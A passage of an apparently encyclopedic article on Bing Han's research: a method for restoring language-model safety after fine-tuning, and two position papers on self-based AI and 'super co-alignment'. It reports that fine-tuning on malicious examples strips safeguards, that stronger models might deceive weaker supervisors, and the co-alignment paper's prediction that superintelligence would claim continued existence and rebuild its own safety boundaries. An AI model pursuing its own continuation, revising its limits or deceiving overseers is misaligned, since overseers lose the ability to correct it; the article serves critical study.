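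Han and colleagues plan to apply TD-MCL to large-scale models, to make them more adaptable and use less energy. They point to DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, which runs only some parts of a large model for each input. TD-MCL also selects which modules to use, but it fixes its links for each task instead of choosing modules for each input. Han and colleagues have so far tested it only on networks with about nine million active connections per task.

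## Work on language-model safety and human–AI alignment

Han has led one paper on large language models, which presents and tests a method for repairing their safety training. She has also co-authored two position papers, which list 20 and 16 authors, on how to build advanced AI that understands people and lives well with them.

### Why fine-tuning weakens safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but customers often fine-tune these models, or train them further on their own examples, which can undo some of the safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning on about 100 malicious examples can break a model's safeguards, and that harmless examples can weaken them too. Models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, are also vulnerable.

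Fine-tuning can make a language model less likely to refuse harmful requests, probably because new training overwrites earlier learning, a problem Han also studied in spiking networks. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights to reduce its errors on the new examples. If those examples contain no harmful requests, the training doesn't penalise the model for no longer refusing them. *Unforgotten Safety* treats this loss as catastrophic forgetting and reports that existing continual-learning methods reduce it.

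Han and six colleagues proposed a method for repairing a language model after fine-tuning. They posted their paper on 8 August 2025 under a title beginning "Fine-Grained Safety Neurons", and the CSAuthors page *Bing Han* lists it under that title. In the January 2026 revision, they renamed the method Multi-Level Safety Continual Projection (MSCP). Han is the first author, followed by Feifei Zhao, Dongcheng Zhao, Guobin Shen, Ping Wu, Yu Shi and Zeng.

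Han had not worked on language-model safety before, but others in her lab had. Shen, Dongcheng Zhao and Zeng had co-written "Jailbreak Antidote" (2024), which describes a method for balancing a language model's safety and usefulness by adjusting its internal activity while it runs.

### Choosing and editing the neurons

MSCP is designed to find a small set of neurons that govern how the model handles harmful requests, and to avoid neurons that ordinary tasks depend on. It first identifies a band of "safety layers" about a third of the way through the model, then selects individual neurons, taking more from that band than from elsewhere.

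Han and colleagues tested bands of layers at different depths in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Bands within the first ten layers did little to reduce harmful answers, because harmful and harmless requests still produce similar activity there. Bands from layer 18 onwards came too late to reverse what earlier layers had done. Layers 10 to 15 worked best. The scores for that band are identical to the paper's main result, so if the team chose the band using the same test prompts, the main result somewhat overstates how well the method works.

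After selecting neurons, MSCP edits them by projection, which keeps the part of a weight change that points in a chosen safe direction and discards the rest. For example, if fine-tuning changed two weights by 0.3 and 0.4, and the safe direction lay entirely along the first weight, projection would keep the 0.3 change and cancel the 0.4 change. In a real model, the safe direction spans a great many weights.

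SafeLoRA, a 2024 method and one of the baselines, gets its direction from the difference between a chat model and the base model it was built from, which is roughly what safety and chat training added. MSCP applies a similar projection to far fewer weights, changing 5.38% of the parameters in the Llama model and 4.67% in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. Neither edit requires retraining.

"Continual" has a narrower meaning here than in Han's spiking-network papers, where a network learns new skills one after another. MSCP starts with a projection based on general safety data. When a new category of harm arises, it uses a small amount of data from that category to find any other relevant neurons and projects again. The aim is to add protection without losing the protection gained from earlier projections.

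### How well the repair worked

Han and colleagues fine-tuned the two models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Two other language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, then rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 is harmless. Han and colleagues also used keywords to estimate how often harmful requests succeeded.

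After Alpaca fine-tuning, the repaired Llama model scored 1.02 with GPT-4o as judge and 1.27 with the larger Llama as judge, while the repaired Qwen model scored 1.37 and 1.36. SafeLoRA's best score was 1.51. The other baselines were Self-Reminder, which adds a safety reminder to the prompt; Goal Priority, which retrains the whole model; and Wanda, a method borrowed from pruning research. By the keyword measure, 14% of harmful requests still succeeded against each repaired model. With Wanda, 16% succeeded on Qwen and 30% on Llama.

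The repair was less complete after training on maths, where MSCP's harmfulness scores were 1.94 and 1.93, but these were still better than the other defences' scores.

A model can become safer by refusing everything, so the team also checked whether the models remained useful. A judge compared answers from the repaired Llama model with those from the fine-tuned model before repair, and preferred the repaired model's answers 54.61% of the time. The figure was 47.37% for SafeLoRA and 54.15% for Wanda. Han and colleagues attribute the improvement to human preferences contained in the safety direction. The improvement may also come from projection undoing part of the Alpaca training and bringing back some of the original chat model's better answers.

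On maths, MSCP scored 53.20%, compared with 52.60% for Wanda and 52.20% for SafeLoRA. All three scores are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests the test had 500 questions. If so, MSCP got three more questions right than Wanda and five more than SafeLoRA.

The evidence is weaker for the continual part of the method. The team projected the Llama model four times, first with general safety data and then with data on animal abuse, child abuse and terrorism. The table gives results for two categories of harm after each projection, and the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the repaired model.

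| Measure | Before repair | General safety | Animal abuse | Child abuse | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism: GPT-4o score | 2.36 | 1.74 | 1.18 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Terrorism: keyword success rate | 20% | 22% | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Privacy: GPT-4o score | 2.36 | 1.56 | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.27 |
| Privacy: Llama score | 2.24 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Privacy: keyword success rate | 34% | 14% | 18% | 24% | 36% |
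| Repaired model preferred | – | 54.61% | 50% | 59.12% | 55.87% |

Most of the safety improvement came from the first two projections. Before the team used terrorism data, the model's answers about terrorism were already almost harmless, and GPT-4o's score rose very slightly afterwards. The categories share most of their safety neurons, and the terrorism step changed only another 0.73% of the parameters. Han and colleagues present this as a sign that the model was settling into a stable state. It also means the later categories were an easy test of whether MSCP can handle a new threat.

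The privacy results contradict the paper's claim that the method learns "without forgetting". By the keyword measure, the success rate fell from 34% to 14% after the first projection, then rose at every step to 36%. The even percentages suggest 50 prompts per category, in which case successful requests rose from 7 to 18. The two judges still rated the final answers as less harmful than the original ones. Keyword measures usually look for stock phrases of refusal, so the model may have given more answers that were harmless but lacked those phrases, though someone would need to read the answers to confirm this.

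Han and colleagues acknowledge that continual learning across more complex and varied kinds of harm needs further study. The method's preprint record lists no journal or conference version.

### Other ways to protect a fine-tuned model

*NLSR*, a 2025 conference paper and close predecessor of MSCP, also describes a training-free method for repairing safety-critical neurons. The method finds these neurons by comparing them before and after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues cite *NLSR* but don't use it as a baseline, so their results don't show whether MSCP's way of choosing neurons is better.

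Later work has tried different approaches. The method in *NeST* (2026) also selects safety neurons, but trains them on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The training takes some computation, but the harmless examples directly discourage the model from refusing too much. GuardSpace, from *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, protects safety during fine-tuning, so it does not help with a model whose safety is already damaged.

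For any projection method, the direction may not matter, and shrinking the fine-tuning changes might work just as well. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested a SafeLoRA-style projection, which beat equal shrinkage against ordinary attacks but not against attacks that adapted to the defence. None of the four baselines in Han's paper controls for shrinkage.

### BriSe AI and the missing self

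In *Brain-inspired and Self-based Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the older of the two position papers, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues propose a design called BriSe AI. They begin by claiming that existing systems process information in a way that looks intelligent but have no sense of self, and so don't truly understand anything.

Zeng and colleagues draw on arguments by René Descartes and John Searle. Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" links thinking to self-awareness. Searle's Chinese Room describes a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. A machine could likewise pass Alan Turing's conversation test without understanding anything. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a machine can't really think unless its builders give it a self.

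Neither argument establishes their conclusion. Descartes inferred his own existence from the fact that he was thinking, which leaves open whether something without a model of itself could think. Searle's argument applies to any program, however elaborate. If it shows that current AI doesn't understand, it also shows that a program with a model of itself doesn't, because the person in the room could follow the rules for that model too.

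The design itself doesn't depend on the philosophy. It has five levels, each building on those below.

| Level | Name | What the system should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perception and Learning | Recognise its surroundings through its sensors |
| 1 | Bodily Self | Model its own body, predict its movements and use tools |
| 2 | Autonomous Self | Explore, remember and recognise the effects of its own actions |
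| 3 | Social Self | Tell itself apart from others and infer what they think and feel |
| 4 | Conceptual Self | Form an abstract idea of its identity, roles, values and goals |

A robot would start at level 1 by moving at random and learning how its body responds, somewhat like an infant. The higher levels also monitor and adjust the lower ones. According to Zeng and colleagues, this feedback turns information processing into understanding.

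The psychologist Ulric Neisser distinguished five kinds of self-knowledge in 1988, and Tony Prescott later adapted the idea for robots. Zeng and colleagues consider both schemes too coarse to build, and they break each level into smaller abilities, which has the practical advantage that engineers can work on them separately. But at level 2 they go from a system that tracks the results of its actions to one that has "self-consciousness". A robot could track those results without any inner experience, and they don't explain how tracking would produce it.

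BriSe AI runs on BrainCog, the lab's platform for spiking networks, and is meant to combine many abilities. The one closest to Han's research is continual learning. Her role in the paper was probably small, since she is fifteenth of 20 authors and the paper lists Zeng, Feifei Zhao, Yuxuan Zhao, Dongcheng Zhao and Enmeng Lu as equal main contributors.

### Super co-alignment

The other position paper applies similar ideas to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. It first appeared in April 2025 as *Redefining Superalignment* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). An early version lists Feifei Zhao first and Han fifth of 14 authors. The version of 28 June 2025 is titled *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and lists Zeng first and Han tenth of 16.

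Superalignment is the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than humans in line with human intentions and values. Developers now commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers. Zhao and colleagues expect this to fail with superintelligence, because people won't be able to judge its work well enough. Researchers have tried using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, and in one experiment, supervision from a GPT-2-level model brought out much of GPT-4's ability. But a stronger model might learn to deceive a weaker supervisor.

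Han and co-authors object to setting values in one direction, from humans to AI, and better supervision wouldn't fully answer that objection. Human values differ between cultures and change over time, so a fixed set would become outdated. They also see no reason why a superintelligence should or would keep conventional human values, since they think it would be able and willing to improve on them. They expect it to ask for rights of its own, including privacy, dignity and continued existence. They therefore argue that humans and AI should work out shared values together, which they call super co-alignment.

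The prediction about what a superintelligence would want is the weakest step in the argument. Being able to revise one's values isn't a reason to do so. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Zhao and colleagues cite on another point, Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and that a capable system would usually have reason to protect the goals it already has. On that view, developers who instilled the right values early could expect them to last. Zhao and colleagues' own proposal depends on something like this, because they want to instil empathy in AI while people can still control it and expect the empathy to survive as the AI grows stronger.

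Their proposal has an external part and an internal part. Externally, automated tools would test an AI's values, search for failures and explain what caused them. People would set firm limits and make the final decisions. The tools would leave people less to check, but people would then depend on the tools being right about a system that may be trying to fool them.

The internal part starts from an account of how morality evolved, in which mammals' care for their offspring extended over time to mates, relatives and larger groups. Zhao and colleagues want AI to develop in a similar way, a process they compare to "teaching a child". It would first acquire a sense of self, including an awareness of how its actions affect others. It would then learn theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, and affective empathy, the sharing of what they feel.

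These are largely the abilities in the middle levels of BriSe AI. In the 2024 paper, a self was mainly a way to achieve real understanding, but here it is also a source of moral motivation.

Zhao and colleagues warn that the same abilities could make AI more dangerous, because a system that understands what people believe is better placed to deceive and manipulate them. They cite research showing that language models can already induce false beliefs in other agents. A system can use theory of mind to infer what someone wants without caring about that person. Empathy is meant to make it care, and human oversight is a safeguard in case it doesn't. Oversight is also needed for moral dilemmas, where even a well-meaning AI might choose differently from the people it affects.

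The proposal doesn't make clear whether humans or the AI would prevail in a serious disagreement. Humans would have the final say, but they and superintelligence would develop the values jointly. Some limits would be inviolable, but the AI would rebuild its own safety boundaries as human values change. These positions could be compatible if humans are in charge now and share authority later, and Zhao and colleagues do reserve the joint design of values for AI at or above human level. But they don't explain how people would decide that a system had earned that authority, or how people could take it back.

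The paper is a roadmap and reports no experiments. It cites as early evidence two 2024 studies, led by Feifei Zhao and Haibo Tong, in which simulated agents with forms of empathy put others' interests ahead of their own when the two conflicted. Neither study appears in Han's bibliography. Such simple agents can show that the mechanism works on a small scale, but they can't deceive their designers, and deception is the problem the proposal most needs to solve.

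No published reply to super co-alignment is known. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents an evolutionary model that bears on the same question, though it wasn't written as a reply. In the model, alignment benefits AI systems while they depend on people to restore them and people favour the aligned ones. Human control can establish alignment, but alignment gradually erodes once control ends unless people continue to reward it. If AI can grow without human help, alignment can disappear entirely. These results support the lab's view that one-way control isn't enough and that the relationship has to benefit both sides. They also give reason to doubt that empathy instilled early will last, because a trait that no longer helps AI systems spread may die out however they acquired it.

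### Han's own views on alignment

Neither position paper is good evidence of Han's own views. Co-authors normally accept a paper's general argument, but with this many authors it is impossible to tell which passages she wrote or would defend. All her listed publications are co-authored, and no talk or interview in which she discusses alignment has been found, although one may exist.

Her affiliations don't suggest a separate role in AI safety either. Like the language-model paper, the June 2025 version of the co-alignment paper lists her only under the CASIA lab and the university, while several co-authors are also listed under the Beijing AI safety bodies.

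The language-model paper is a better guide to Han's work because she led it, and its approach is much more conventional. Han and colleagues treat safety as something engineers can locate in a network and restore from outside. They cite neither BriSe AI nor super co-alignment, and their method doesn't give the model a sense of self or a role in shaping its values. The method would fit within the external half of the lab's proposal, which calls for tools that find the exact source of a failure and correct it.
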